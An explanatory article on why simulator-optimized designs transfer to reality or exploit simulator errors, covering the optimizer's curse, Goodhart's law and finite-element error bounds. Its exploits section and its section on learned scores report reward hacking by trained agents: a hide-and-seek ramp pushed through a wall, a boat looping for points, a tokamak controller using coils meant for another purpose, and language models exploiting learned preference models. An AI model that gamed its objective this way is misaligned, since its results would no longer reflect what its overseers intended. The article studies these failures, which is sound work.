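# Why some physical simulators yield optimized designs that transfer to reality while others invite exploits

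## Simulators, optimizers and the designs they produce

In simulation-based design, a computer searches for a good design before anyone builds it, using two programs. A simulator predicts how a candidate would perform, either by solving physical equations approximately or by using a model learned from data. An optimizer proposes candidates and uses their predicted scores to propose better ones. Engineers use the pair to design aircraft wings, optical chips and structural parts, and to train the controllers that make robots walk.

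Every simulator makes errors, and an optimizer keeps whatever scores well, even if the score comes from an error. In some fields, optimized designs work roughly as predicted when people build them, while in others optimizers have produced behaviour that no physical object could reproduce. One proposed explanation is a difference in the physics being simulated.

### What a simulator computes

Take a metal bracket with one end bolted to a wall and a weight hanging from the other. How far does the free end sag? The theory of elasticity supplies equations for every point in the metal, but for an awkward shape nobody can solve them with pen and paper. The simulator therefore divides the bracket into small blocks, called elements, and gives each one a small table of numbers (its stiffness matrix) describing how strongly its corners resist being moved. *A differentiable structural analysis framework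 for high-performance design optimization* (2024) describes the next step, which assembles these tables into one large matrix K for the whole structure. The simulator then solves

K u = b

where b lists the loads and u the displacement of every corner. If the weight doubles, every displacement doubles too, and that proportionality is what "linear" means here. It holds for real metal as long as the deformation stays small.

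A walking robot has no single equation of this kind. The simulator stores the position and velocity of every joint and updates them in short cycles. In each cycle, the controller reads the current state and sets the motor torques. The simulator then calculates the resulting forces, including those between the feet and the floor, and advances the whole body's state by one small time step. Ten seconds of walking in steps of two milliseconds takes 5,000 cycles. Each cycle starts from the result of the one before, so an early error affects every later cycle. Contact also switches on and off abruptly as the feet land and lift.

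The design x could be the thickness of each part of the bracket or the settings of the robot's controller. The simulator returns a simulated score f̂(x), such as stiffness or distance walked, and the built object has a true performance f(x). Problems arise when the two differ.

### Where the errors come from

*A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing* (Roy and Oberkampf, 2011) sorts the sources of error into a model's inputs, its numerical approximations and its form.

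Model-form error comes from equations that leave out or misstate part of the physics. The National Research Council's *Sources of Uncertainty and Error* (2012) gives the example of an aluminium rod striking an aluminium plate at high speed. The analyst starts with the widely accepted laws of conservation of mass, momentum and energy, then treats the metal as a compressible fluid because its strength matters little at such pressures. Added assumptions like this often hold over a much narrower range than the basic laws, and the prediction is good only where all the assumptions hold. The bracket model assumes that the metal springs back. If an optimizer makes one arm so thin that it bends permanently, the equation K u = b still returns a definite answer, even though that assumption no longer holds. For the robot, the weak point is contact. *Lodos* (2026), which presents a new contact simulator,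 reports that most simulators commonly used in robotics cannot produce the exact friction force needed to keep an object still.

Even correct equations need parameter values, such as the stiffness of an alloy or the friction of rubber on tile. Uncertainty in these values is a separate source of error from the form of the model, but the two are easy to confuse. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a statistical framework by Kennedy and O'Hagan that separates them by adding an explicit term for the discrepancy that remains when the parameters take their best possible values. Without that term, the fitted parameters compensate for the model's errors and appear more certain than they are. For example, a friction coefficient tuned until a wrong contact law reproduces one gait may predict another gait poorly.

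Discretization error comes from using finite blocks and finite time steps. Roy and Oberkampf say it is often the largest numerical error and is hard to estimate in practical problems. Iteration adds a related error, because programs usually solve large systems of equations by repeatedly improving a guess and stop when the changes look small or time runs out. Rounding to a finite number of digits adds a little more error. Roy and Oberkampf also say that numerical errors behave like the bias of a badly calibrated instrument, not like random noise. Noise would tend to average out over repeated tests of a design, but a repeatable error in the design's favour remains on every run, and the search can build on it.

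Simulators can also contain coding mistakes, which the National Research Council calls "the rule, not the exception" in complex programs. Their effect is nearly impossible to estimate, because people normally fix the bugs they know about.

Finally, a manufactured object differs from its design. Roy and Oberkampf give the example of a factory that makes parts with a nominal length of 0.5 metres, none of which is exactly that long. A simulator may therefore predict correctly how the designed part would behave but be wrong about the parts the factory makes.

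### How optimizers search

Evolutionary methods score a population of designs, discard the worst, make altered copies of the best and repeat. Reinforcement learning trains a controller (a "policy") by trial and error, making actions more likely when high reward follows them. Both can work using only the simulator's inputs and outputs, but they then need a large number of runs. In electromagnetic design, global searches such as evolution are practical only for well under a hundred variables, according to Pestourie (2025) in *Fast approximate solvers for metamaterials design in electromagnetism*.

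Language models have recently been used as optimizers too. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), an agent read the results of each simulation and edited a computer model of a magnesium stent, a mesh tube that holds an artery open. The stent model had about 1,650 adjustable values. The agent cut the strain score by a third using fifteen simulations and $19 of language model calls.

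For very large numbers of variables, engineers need the gradient, which lists how much the score would change if each variable moved slightly. The optimizer uses it to adjust all the variables at once in the direction of improvement. The obvious way to get the gradient is to nudge each variable in turn and rerun the simulation. *Adjoint methods for stellarator shape optimization and sensitivity analysis* (2020) counts N + 1 solves for N variables with this approach and two with the adjoint method.

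The bracket shows where the saving comes from. Let the score J be the sag at one chosen point, so that J = gᵀu, where g is a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the point. The first solve is the ordinary simulation, K u = b. Now change the thickness p_j of block number j while the load stays the same. Differentiating the equation gives

K (∂u/∂p_j) = −(∂K/∂p_j) u.

Solving this afresh for every block is the expensive route. But the optimizer needs only the change in the sag, and that is

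∂J/∂p_j = −gᵀ K⁻¹ (∂K/∂p_j) u.

The factor gᵀK⁻¹ is the same for every block, so it is enough to compute it once. That is the second solve, Kᵀλ = g, and afterwards

∂J/∂p_j = −λᵀ (∂K/∂p_j) u.

Changing one block alters only a few entries of K, so each of these products takes only a few multiplications. If one solve takes a minute, nudging a million variables one at a time would take nearly two years. This method would take about two minutes, plus a little time for the products.

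*The Adjoint Approach to Design, Data Assimilation and Error Analysis* (Giles, 1998) reduces the method to an identity, which is gᵀu = λᵀb in the bracket's notation. Each entry of λ is therefore the change in the score that a unit load at that place would cause. The gradient is large where the real load deforms a block and forces in that block also affect the chosen point.

*From Inverse Problems to Adjoint Gradients* (Kia, 2026) derives the same two solves for any simulation that a computer can represent as a system of smooth equations. If the simulation runs through time, the second solve runs backwards from the last step to the first. Kia traces the method's use from wings with hundreds of variables to full structures and optical devices. *Giga-voxel computational morphogenesis for structural design* (2017) applied the method to an aeroplane wing made of about a billion small cubes, and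 estimated that this would reduce the wing's mass by 2 to 5 per cent. *Inverse design for scalable photonic systems* (2026) describes the standard method in optics as one forward and one backward simulation per improvement.

The method follows the local slope, so it settles on a good design near its starting point. Pestourie notes that nobody can expect to find the best design overall in so large a space. The method also gives the slope of f̂, not of f. Kia recommends differentiating the discretized equations because the result is exactly the gradient of the score the program evaluates. That gradient includes the effects of discretization errors, so the optimizer will exploit them as readily as it exploits the physics.

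Adjoint gradients can also be used for nonlinear problems. *Interactive Co-Design of Form and Function for Legged Robots* (2018) uses them to design walking machines. Still, much linear field design uses gradients while much robot training uses trial and error, so the optimizer as well as the physics could contribute to any difference in outcomes.

### Exploits and transfer

A design transfers when its real performance is close to its simulated score, or at least better than that of the designs it was meant to beat. An exploit is a design whose high simulated score comes from an error in the simulator. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from a simulated game of hide-and-seek. The hiding team learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that made it pass through the wall, so the seekers could no longer use it.

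A design can fall short of its simulated score without being an exploit. Suppose twenty brackets are equally good and the simulator's errors average out to zero across them. The bracket with the highest score is the one the simulator overrates most, so it will fall short of that score when built, even though it is as sound as the others. *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls this effect simulation optimization bias and shows that it appears in robot training even when the errors in the simulator's parameters are unbiased. With an exploit, correcting the simulator's error removes most of the reason for choosing the design. The difference is a matter of degree, and in practice the useful check is whether the built design still beats its rivals.

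A badly chosen objective is a different fault. Dharna and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which the trained player circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets for points, and never finished the course. The game counted the points correctly, but they were the wrong thing to maximize. Their collection also includes a physical example, from a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnets. A learned controller transferred to the real machine and held the plasma stable, but it did so by using coils intended for another purpose. The physicists asked the team not to do it again because of the mechanical strain on the machine, which the objective had not taken into account.

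Real cases can mix these faults. In *Optimized Three-Dimensional Photovoltaic Structures with LLM guided Tree Search* (2026), a search guided by a language model produced solar structures with extremely high scores. Some had tiers floating in the air, which nobody had thought to forbid. Others took advantage of the optics simulator's discreteness, which makes them exploits in the strict sense. The simple account of why designs transfer implies that such exploits should be rare in optics.

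### The argument under test

On that account, an optimizer can exploit only the errors its search can reach. Few such errors remain in electromagnetics and small-strain elasticity, where the physics is linear and engineers have checked it against measurement for decades. Many remain in rigid-body simulators, which have to handle contact, friction and thousands of time steps. Optimized designs should therefore transfer from linear solvers, while exploits should come from contact simulators.

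Pestourie describes the linear case from a working researcher's perspective. Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields, are so reliable that researchers in the field attribute mismatches between full simulations and experiments to fabrication. That attribution needs checking case by case. The article also reports that a full simulation of a flat optical device one centimetre across, with about a billion variables, would take months. Designers therefore use approximate solvers that take days, or learned models that take seconds. These are accurate only under narrower conditions, so the program the optimizer runs can be inaccurate even when the equations are reliable.

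The design problem can also be nonlinear even when the physics is linear. The bracket's sag is proportional to the load but not to the thickness of the metal, which is what the optimizer changes. If linear physics protects a designer, it must do so by keeping the simulator accurate for every shape the search can reach.

If this argument is right, devices optimized in linear field solvers should perform close to their simulated scores once built, and any shortfall should come from manufacture or materials. A design that exploited a linear solver would count against this prediction. Robots optimized in contact simulators should often rely on exploits, and should fail on hardware unless engineers take special measures. A robot that was optimized in an ordinary contact simulator and walked on hardware without those measures would count against the argument too.

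A mathematical bound on a solver's error can cover designs that nobody has tried, but it only limits the error in solving the equations, not any error in the equations themselves. A reported exploit proves that an optimizer could find an error in the simulator. We can't estimate how often this happens from such reports, because people write up the surprising cases.

Comparing a simulator with measurements shows how accurate it is on the cases measured. Even there, the difference between simulation and experiment combines modelling error with numerical errors, wrong inputs and experimental error, as *Verification and Validation* (2021) explains. The optimizer may also reach cases that nobody has measured. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), retrained copies of a four-legged robot's learned simulator all predicted short stretches of motion better than the original, but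 most of them produced worse walking controllers.

Tests of real devices and robots provide the most direct evidence, although failures are probably published less often than successes. Safety margins are indirect evidence because they reflect how much error engineers expect when they will be held responsible for a collapse. In experiments on learned models, researchers can use an ordinary program in place of reality and compute both f̂(x) and f(x) for thousands of designs, which is rarely possible with hardware.

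## How much an optimizer can gain from a simulator's errors

Let e(x) = f̂(x) − f(x) be the simulator's error on design x, so a positive error means the simulated score is too high. Among the designs a search can reach, let x̂ have the highest simulated score and x* the best true performance. The regret is the true performance lost by building x̂ instead of x*, which is f(x*) − f(x̂). Simple algebra gives an upper bound on it.

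### A limit on regret

Since f = f̂ − e,

f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f̂(x*) − f̂(x̂)] + [e(x̂) − e(x*)].

The first bracket can't be positive, because x̂ has the highest simulated score. The regret is therefore at most e(x̂) − e(x*). This difference can't exceed the spread of e, which is the gap between its largest and smallest values over the reachable designs. If the error never exceeds ε in either direction, the regret is at most 2ε.

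Regret can come very close to that limit. Suppose the simulator's scores can be off by up to 2 points. Design A would score 100 in reality, but the simulator gives it 102. Design B would score 103.9 in reality, but the simulator gives it 101.9. The optimizer picks A, which is actually 3.9 points worse than B.

Bias misleads a search only when it differs from one design to another. If a simulator overrates every design by ten points, the spread of its error is zero and the top-scoring design is still the best, although it will perform ten points below the prediction. Roy and Oberkampf's comparison of numerical error to a badly calibrated instrument needs this qualification. The limit can also be much too pessimistic, because a simulator that doubled every score would make enormous errors and still rank the designs correctly.

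The same algebra works with any other design in place of x*, such as the bracket a company already makes. The real improvement equals the simulated improvement minus the difference between the simulator's errors on the two designs. If the simulated improvement is 20 points and no error exceeds 2 points, the real improvement is at least 16. If the optimizer stops δ short of the highest simulated score, the bound on regret rises by δ.

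Even a moderately accurate simulator can support aggressive optimization if its accuracy holds for every design the optimizer can reach. For some linear equations, mathematicians can prove a bound on the discretization error that holds for all of these designs.

### Why average accuracy is not enough

Validation studies often report an average error over a sample of cases, but an average puts almost no limit on regret. A simulator that is wrong by 5,000 points on one design out of a million and exact on the rest has an average error of 0.005 points.

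Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, give a simple example in which a decision-maker chooses a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises linearly to a peak and then drops to zero at t = 1. An analyst with unlimited, noise-free data from the whole range fits a straight line through the origin. If the peak is 100 points high and lies at t = 0.99, the line fits well almost everywhere, with a root-mean-square error of about 6 points. But the line keeps rising to the end, so the optimizer chooses t = 1, where the model predicts 99.5 and the true outcome is zero. Moving the peak closer to 1 can make the average error arbitrarily small, but the optimizer still chooses t = 1 and the true outcome there is still zero.

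The analyst already has infinite data, so more wouldn't help. A second model fitted to separate data wouldn't help either, because it would be the same line. The sudden drop is artificial, but Bastani and colleagues argue that it isn't needed in problems with many variables, because a model can err upwards in far more places.

They also built a synthetic version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities, in which no assignment could do better than a random one. When they optimized the assignment against a fitted model and then evaluated the result with a model, the reported employment gains were around 60 per cent. Of 55 comparable papers they found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 evaluated their decisions this way.

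### The optimizer's curse

Bias in the model causes the trouble in that example, but unbiased estimates lead to disappointment too, as the earlier example of twenty equally good brackets illustrates. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name and proved it for any set of unbiased estimates. The proof follows from the regret equation, rearranged:

e(x̂) = e(x*) + regret + [f̂(x̂) − f̂(x*)].

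The last two terms are never negative. If the estimates are unbiased, the first term averages zero, because the true scores alone determine which design is x*. The average error on the winner is therefore zero or more, and the average regret can't exceed the average overestimate.

Suppose n designs are equally good and the simulator's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 per cent. The winner's overestimate is then the largest of n random errors. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) shows how to calculate its average. If F(v) is the chance that one error falls below v, the chance that all n do is F(v) to the power n, and the average of the largest error follows from that. It is 0.85 per cent for three designs, 1.54 for ten, 3.2 for a thousand and 4.9 for a million, so going from a thousand designs to a million adds less than two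 percentage points.

*WingBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for better wing designs, uses this reasoning to explain why a learned model overestimates the quality of the designs a search selects. When the designs are equally good, the overestimate does not make the choice worse. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) accordingly describes the curse as over-optimism about the value of a choice, not as bad decision-making.

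The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart. For three options whose true values are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, it is 0.54 standard deviations, and at a spacing of two it is 0.21. These values come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). Smith and Winkler had originally reported 0.22 and 0.05 because of an error in their simulation model. The correction leaves their qualitative conclusion unchanged, but the overestimate shrinks more slowly than the original paper suggested. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's notes.

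The optimizer's curse is also weaker when designs share the same errors. Smith and Winkler give an example with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 per cent of the time, and the decision-maker picks an overestimated option. If the estimates are always too high or too low together, the overestimate averages zero. A coarse mesh that makes every bracket look slightly too stiff produces mostly shared error, while a friction law that is wrong for sliding feet but right for planted ones produces errors that differ between designs.

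### Small errors everywhere, or large errors in a few places

The damage depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. Imagine a million designs whose true scores follow a bell curve with an average of 100 points and a standard deviation of 5. The best of them would score about 124.3. One simulator is noisy, with an independent error on every design that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The other is exact, except that it overrates one design in 10,000, at random, by 50 points. A search that scores all million designs gives these results on average:

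| | Noisy simulator | Nearly exact simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of error | 0.8 | 0.005 |
| Simulated score of winner | 124.8 | 162.5 |
| True performance of winner | 123.8 | 112.5 |
| Regret | 0.5 | 11.8 |

The nearly exact simulator has an average error 160 times smaller, but its regret is about 25 times larger. It overrates about 100 of a million designs, and the optimizer picks the best of those 100.

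Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem. An engineer who checked 200 random designs against perfect measurements would have a 98 per cent chance of finding no error. The simulator would also be excellent for comparing ten designs drawn up by hand, because the chance that any of them is overrated is only one in a thousand. It can therefore work well for designers for years and then fail when someone connects it to an optimizer.

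In this example, the errors fall on good and bad designs alike, so the winner is still better than average. The loss would be larger if the simulator mostly overrated poor designs, such as brackets with arms so thin that they bend permanently. Real optimizers also don't sample at random. If the simulated score rises gradually towards an error, a gradient method or an evolutionary search will follow it there, even if random sampling would almost never find that error. But a gradient method may miss an isolated error with no slope leading to it.

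### Correcting the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with what the analyst believed beforehand. The analyst states a prior distribution for the true scores and describes how accurate the estimates are. Bayes' rule then gives the average true score of each option in light of its estimate, and the analyst ranks the options by that. If both distributions are bell curves, the corrected score is

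m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] (f̂(x) − m),

where m is the average true score, τ the standard deviation of the true scores and σ that of the errors. For the noisy simulator the fraction is 25/26. The winner's 124.8 becomes 123.8, which is what the design delivers.

When the simulator is equally accurate for every design, the correction changes the forecast but not the choice, because every score shrinks by the same fraction. The choice can change when the simulator is less accurate for some designs than for others. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 point for conventional brackets and 10 for unusual ones. The correction lowers a conventional bracket's score from 110 to 109.6 and an unusual one's from 130 to 106, so the conventional bracket is the better choice.

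*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that this procedure removes the average disappointment and never makes the choice worse on average, but both results require the prior to match reality. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the probabilities. This is a serious problem for the nearly exact simulator. An analyst who assumed small bell-curve errors would correct the winner's score from 162.5 only to 160.1, although the true value is 112.5. An analyst who knew about the rare 50-point errors would recognize one in the winner's score, because no score without one would be that high. So the correction works only for someone who already knows about the rare large errors, which are the hardest to find by testing.

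Another remedy is to choose a design using one estimate and judge it using a second. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows that the second estimate is free of the selection effect if it is unbiased and independent of the first. Rerunning the same simulator doesn't provide such an estimate, because its systematic errors will recur. A finer mesh may remove some discretization error, and a physical test can also expose mistakes in the equations.

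### Thin and heavy tails

The two imaginary simulators illustrate a general difference between distributions in their tails, which describe how quickly large values become rare. Large values become rare extremely fast in a bell curve but slowly in a power law, which is why a power law's tail is called heavy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied how distribution tails affect optimization. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the measure is the true goal plus an independent error, as in f̂ = f + e. They asked whether the measure and the goal are still correlated among the options that score highest on the measure.

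If true performance and the simulator's error both follow bell curves, the correlation between score and true performance fades very slowly as selection gets stricter. By El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rough criterion, the noisy simulator's scores would stay informative until selection became stricter than about one design in 270,000. If true performance has a maximum and the error has an exponential tail, which is somewhat heavier than a bell curve's, stricter selection raises true performance only up to a plateau. They call this a weak Goodhart's law.

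They use "strong" only for cases where further selection does harm, which can happen when errors follow a power law. With a bounded goal, average true performance first rises as selection becomes stricter, then falls sharply and ends up where it would have been without selection. This happens because, under a power law, errors of at least size x exceed x on average by an amount proportional to x. A poor design needs a larger error than a good one to reach a very high score, so poor designs that reach it overshoot by more on average. Poor designs are therefore over-represented among the highest scores.

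When the errors have a power-law tail, El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that a correlation of 0.99 between measure and goal may not justify selecting anything narrower than the top 14 per cent, and that selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. If the goal also has a power-law tail, the outcome depends on which tail is heavier, and the measure stays reliable when the goal's tail is heavier.

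A simulator's errors are rarely independent of the quality of the design. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true performance, but has its heaviest tail for the worst options. As selection gets stricter, the average true performance of the selected options eventually falls without limit. They also ran a small numerical experiment on content recommendation, in which the measure underestimated a simulated user's tendency to become addicted. The measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8 across the settings they sampled. Out of 100,000 settings, the one with the highest measured score (61,099) had a true score of 986, while the best available true score was 56,539.

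Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. In the case they call benign, the two jointly follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. Selection then keeps improving true performance even as the correlation at the top fades to zero. They also examine a heavy-tailed error that tends to be large when true performance is low. In that case selection pushes true performance down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The damage therefore depends on which designs have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

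These theorems describe the limit of extremely strict selection, and an engineer can't use them to determine how close a given search is to that limit. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate in advance the point where optimization becomes harmful, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimization. The argument is weaker for a simple part such as a bracket, because the manufacturer can build the optimized design and test it under load before selling any.

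Errors are not always heavy-tailed, either. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied language models trained to score well on a learned model of human preferences, with a penalty for diverging from the original language model. They proved that if the preference model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high scores with no real gain, despite the penalty. When they measured actual preference models, the errors looked light-tailed.

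### When the score is learned from data

The accuracy of a model learned from data depends on what the data cover. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this weakness in reinforcement learning with a learned reward. The reward model learns from state-action pairs, each a situation and an action taken in it. The paper calls it an error-regret mismatch when the reward model has a low average error on those pairs but optimizing it yields a policy with high regret.

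Fluri and colleagues call a distribution D of training data safe if no such mismatch is possible. Every reward model with an average error of at most ε, as a fraction of the reward's range, must then lead to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L. Regret here runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They prove that D is safe if

ε < [(1 − γ)/√2] × [range(J)/range(R)] × min D(s,a) × L.

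R is the reward for one step, J is a policy's total reward over time, and γ sets the weight given to later rewards. The troublesome factor is min D(s,a), the probability of the rarest state-action pair in the training data. If there are a million equally common pairs and the tolerable regret is 0.1, the average error has to be below one part in 14 million, even in the most favourable case. A better proof wouldn't help much, because the bound is tight to within a factor of √2.

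For some problems, no choice of training data is safe. Let ε be 1 per cent, and suppose there are a hundred bad policies that never share a state-action pair. The probabilities in D add up to one, so at least one of these policies uses only pairs that together make up 1 per cent of the data or less. A reward model can assign that policy far too high a reward, be exactly right everywhere else, and still pass the accuracy test. Lukas Fluri's summary of the paper gives the example of a chatbot whose harmful answers can come in countless styles, including ones with a cat emoji in place of every space. Some style will always be rare in the training data. Penalizing the policy for straying from a reference policy doesn't remove the problem.

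Fluri stresses that this is a worst-case analysis. A single badly behaved reward model makes a data distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Deep learning often does better than its worst case, and Fluri leaves open how many practical failures arise this way. The theorems also concern errors in the reward. Errors in a learned model of motion can also grow from step to step.

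### Regret measured exactly

Regret can be calculated directly when the design space is small enough. *Fidelity Regret* (Flynn, 2026) did this for genetic circuits, which are sets of genes that switch one another on and off inside a cell. Flynn scored all 21,362 designs with a simple simulator, which predicted each circuit's steady output, and with more detailed reference models, which predicted properties such as the clarity of the signal and the burden on the cell's growth. Choosing the simple simulator's top design gave an average regret of 37 per cent of the gap between the best and worst designs, and the regret was zero in only 6 of 72 comparisons.

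Part of the regret comes from optimizing the wrong quantity rather than from exploits, because the low-compute simulator doesn't represent the burden on growth. For one yeast library, the average regret was 0.11 for signal quality and 0.80 for growth burden.

Flynn also scored the same selected designs against two references to test whether more optimization makes results worse. Regret measured against growth burden rose from 0.56 to 0.67 as the search intensified; the low-compute simulator's top-ranked design was poor by this reference. Regret fell from 0.31 to 0.20 when the reference was a measure of signal separation, for which the simulator's top-ranked design was also the best.

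Using about a third of the computing budget to re-score the faster simulator's top designs with the reference model cut the average excess regret from 0.305 to 0.016. Using the whole budget on the reference model gave 0.034, because the budget then covered far fewer designs. Flynn chose the fraction using the same data that produced the result, so that fraction may work less well elsewhere. The reference model is also an approximation, built from laboratory measurements of individual gates and never checked against whole circuits in living cells.

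## What can be proved about linear field solvers, and where the proofs run out

For heat flow and small-strain elasticity, mathematicians can bound the discretization error and so limit the regret it causes.

### The closest answer a mesh allows

A heater warms a metal rod of length 1 and conductivity 1 evenly, at a rate of 1 per unit length, while ice keeps both ends at temperature zero. The exact temperature at distance x from one end is u = x(1 − x)/2, which is a parabola. A solver that divides the rod into two linear elements can only approximate this curve with two connected straight segments.

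To choose the height of the tent, the solver uses a property of the exact solution, which satisfies

a(u, v) = ℓ(v)

for every profile v that is zero at the ends. Here a(u, v) is the integral of the product of the two slopes, and ℓ(v) is the integral of the heat input times v. In elasticity u is a displacement, and the equation says that for any small imagined displacement v, the internal stresses do as much work as the loads. The solver looks for a profile u_h on the mesh that satisfies the same equation, but only for those v that the mesh can represent. Written out node by node, this is the system K u = b from the bracket example.

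Subtracting the two equations gives a(u − u_h, v_h) = 0 for every v_h on the mesh. Chouly, Duprez and colleagues (2026), in *A posteriori error estimation for coarse or distorted meshes*, use the standard name for this property, Galerkin orthogonality. It works like a right angle. If the energy norm ‖v‖ is the square root of a(v, v), Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖u − v_h‖² = ‖u − u_h‖² + ‖u_h − v_h‖²

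for any other profile v_h on the mesh. No profile on the mesh is therefore closer to the truth than u_h. This is Céa's lemma in its simplest form, and it means that the error depends only on how well the mesh can approximate the true solution.

For the common four-node elements of size h, Pimanov and Oseledets (2017), in *Robust topology optimization using a posteriori error estimator*, give the standard estimate

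‖u − u_h‖² ≤ C h^(2s) |u|²,

where C depends on the shape of the elements, s measures how smooth the true solution is and |u| is a matching measure of its size. If the solution is smooth, s is 1, and halving the elements divides the squared error by four.

### Computed compliance is always too low

Structural designers often minimize compliance, Φ = ℓ(u), which is the work done by the loads. Thermal compliance is low when heat escapes easily. The solver computes Φ_h = ℓ(u_h) instead, and an exact formula relates the two.

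The true solution gives Φ = a(u, u), and the computed one gives Φ_h = a(u_h, u_h). Setting v = u_h in the exact equation gives a(u, u_h) = ℓ(u_h) = Φ_h. Therefore

‖u − u_h‖² = a(u, u) − 2a(u, u_h) + a(u_h, u_h) = Φ − 2Φ_h + Φ_h,

which rearranges to

Φ = Φ_h + ‖u − u_h‖².

The error term can't be negative, so the computed compliance is never higher than the true one. The rod's true compliance is 1/12, or 0.0833. Two elements give 0.0625, which is 25 per cent too low. The error falls to 6 per cent with four elements and 0.25 per cent with twenty. In a structure, this error arises because the mesh allows only deformations its elements can represent, and a structure with fewer ways to deform is stiffer.

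An optimizer can therefore lower Φ_h either by making the design stiffer or by increasing the solver's error. Pimanov and Oseledets call designs that result from the latter "false minima".

The fixed sign of the error also helps bound the regret. If the score is −Φ_h, the simulator's error e(x) equals ‖u − u_h‖² and is never negative. The regret is at most e(x̂) − e(x*), so it is at most e(x̂), the error on the chosen design. An engineer can therefore bound the regret due to discretization by bounding the solver's error on that design alone.

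This assumes that the optimizer has found the lowest Φ_h, which is rarely certain. A comparison with an existing design doesn't need that assumption, because the true improvement is at least the simulated improvement minus the error on the new design.

### Bounds from both sides

The solver gives a lower bound on compliance. An upper bound comes from a different kind of guess, one about the flow of heat instead of the temperature. The guessed flow p must balance, so that all the heat produced in any piece of the object leaves it, but it need not correspond to any temperature profile. For objects whose boundary is held at zero or insulated, an identity found by Prager and Synge in 1947 then gives

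∫ |p|²/k = Φ + ∫ |p − σ|²/k,

where k is the conductivity and σ the true flow. The last term can't be negative, so the left-hand side is at least Φ.

In the rod, half the heat leaves through each end. Suppose we guess instead that 40 per cent leaves on the left and 60 per cent on the right. Then p = x − 0.4, and the integral is 0.0933. Together with the two-element solution, this poor guess proves that the compliance lies between 0.0625 and 0.0933.

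Real programs build p from the computed solution by solving a small problem around each mesh vertex. In Chouly and colleagues' tests, each small problem had at most 43 unknowns. A more general form of the identity then bounds ‖u − u_h‖ itself, with no unknown constant. The bound remains true when elements are badly shaped, though it may be pessimistic. It held in all 49 of Chouly and colleagues' computations, including some on a mesh with a cell of zero area.

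Other common error estimators do not come with this guarantee. One type smooths the computed flow and treats the size of the change as the error. It underestimated the error in every run on a square domain. The Bank–Weiser estimator was more precise on well-shaped meshes, but it underestimated the error on an L-shaped domain, and nothing in its output signaled the failure. An optimizer could exploit such an estimator just as it exploits a solver.

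Compliance is a special case because the load itself defines the output. For other outputs, such as the average temperature in one corner, the solver's error can have either sign. *A posteriori goal-oriented bounds for the Poisson problem* (Parés, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) bounds such outputs from above and below using the adjoint problem, which also supplies an optimizer's gradients. The gap between the upper and lower bounds is the product of an error bound for the original problem and one for the adjoint, so halving both error bounds cuts the gap to a quarter.

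### Why a checkerboard looks stiff

Topology optimization determines where in a region to put material. The usual method gives each element a density between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid) and makes its stiffness proportional to a power of the density, often the cube. With the cube, a half-dense element has only an eighth of the full stiffness, which discourages intermediate values.

With four-node square elements and no further precautions, the results often contain patches where solid and empty elements alternate like a chessboard. In the exact equations, such a patch has no stiffness because its solid squares touch only at their corners, and a single point can't transmit a force.

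If the whole patch stretches evenly, with every node moving in proportion to its position, each solid element deforms exactly as it would in a solid plate. The two solid elements that meet diagonally at each node carry the same stress and pull on the node with equal and opposite forces. Every node is therefore in balance, and the even stretch is the solver's solution. Half the elements store as much energy as they would in a solid plate and the other half store none, so the computed stiffness is exactly half that of solid material in every direction.

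Nine-node elements have extra nodes in the middle of each side and at the centre. In a checkerboard, each of these nodes belongs to only one solid element, so it can move without pulling on another. The element's corners still stretch apart, but its middle stretches less. For a material with a Poisson's ratio of 0.3, a typical value for metals, minimizing the energy of this deformation gives about 0.17 of the solid stiffness when the patch stretches along the sides of the squares. This is better than 0.5 but still too high, because the true value is zero.

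The optimizer favors a checkerboard because it has half the computed stiffness of a solid plate for half the material. A uniform half-dense patch uses as much material but has only a quarter of the checkerboard's computed stiffness. No real structure can match the checkerboard either, since theory limits a half-empty plate that is equally stiff in all directions to a quarter of the solid plate's stiffness. Rahmatalla and Swan (2004), in *A Q4/Q4 continuum structural topology optimization implementation*, describe checkerboards as "quite natural" results of minimizing compliance with these elements.

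Using smaller elements throughout does not solve the problem. *HoneyTop90* (2022) optimized a beam with square elements on a 90 by 30 mesh and again on a 180 by 60 mesh, and both designs contained checkerboards. The finer mesh allowed a finer pattern, and the calculation above gives the same answer at any scale.

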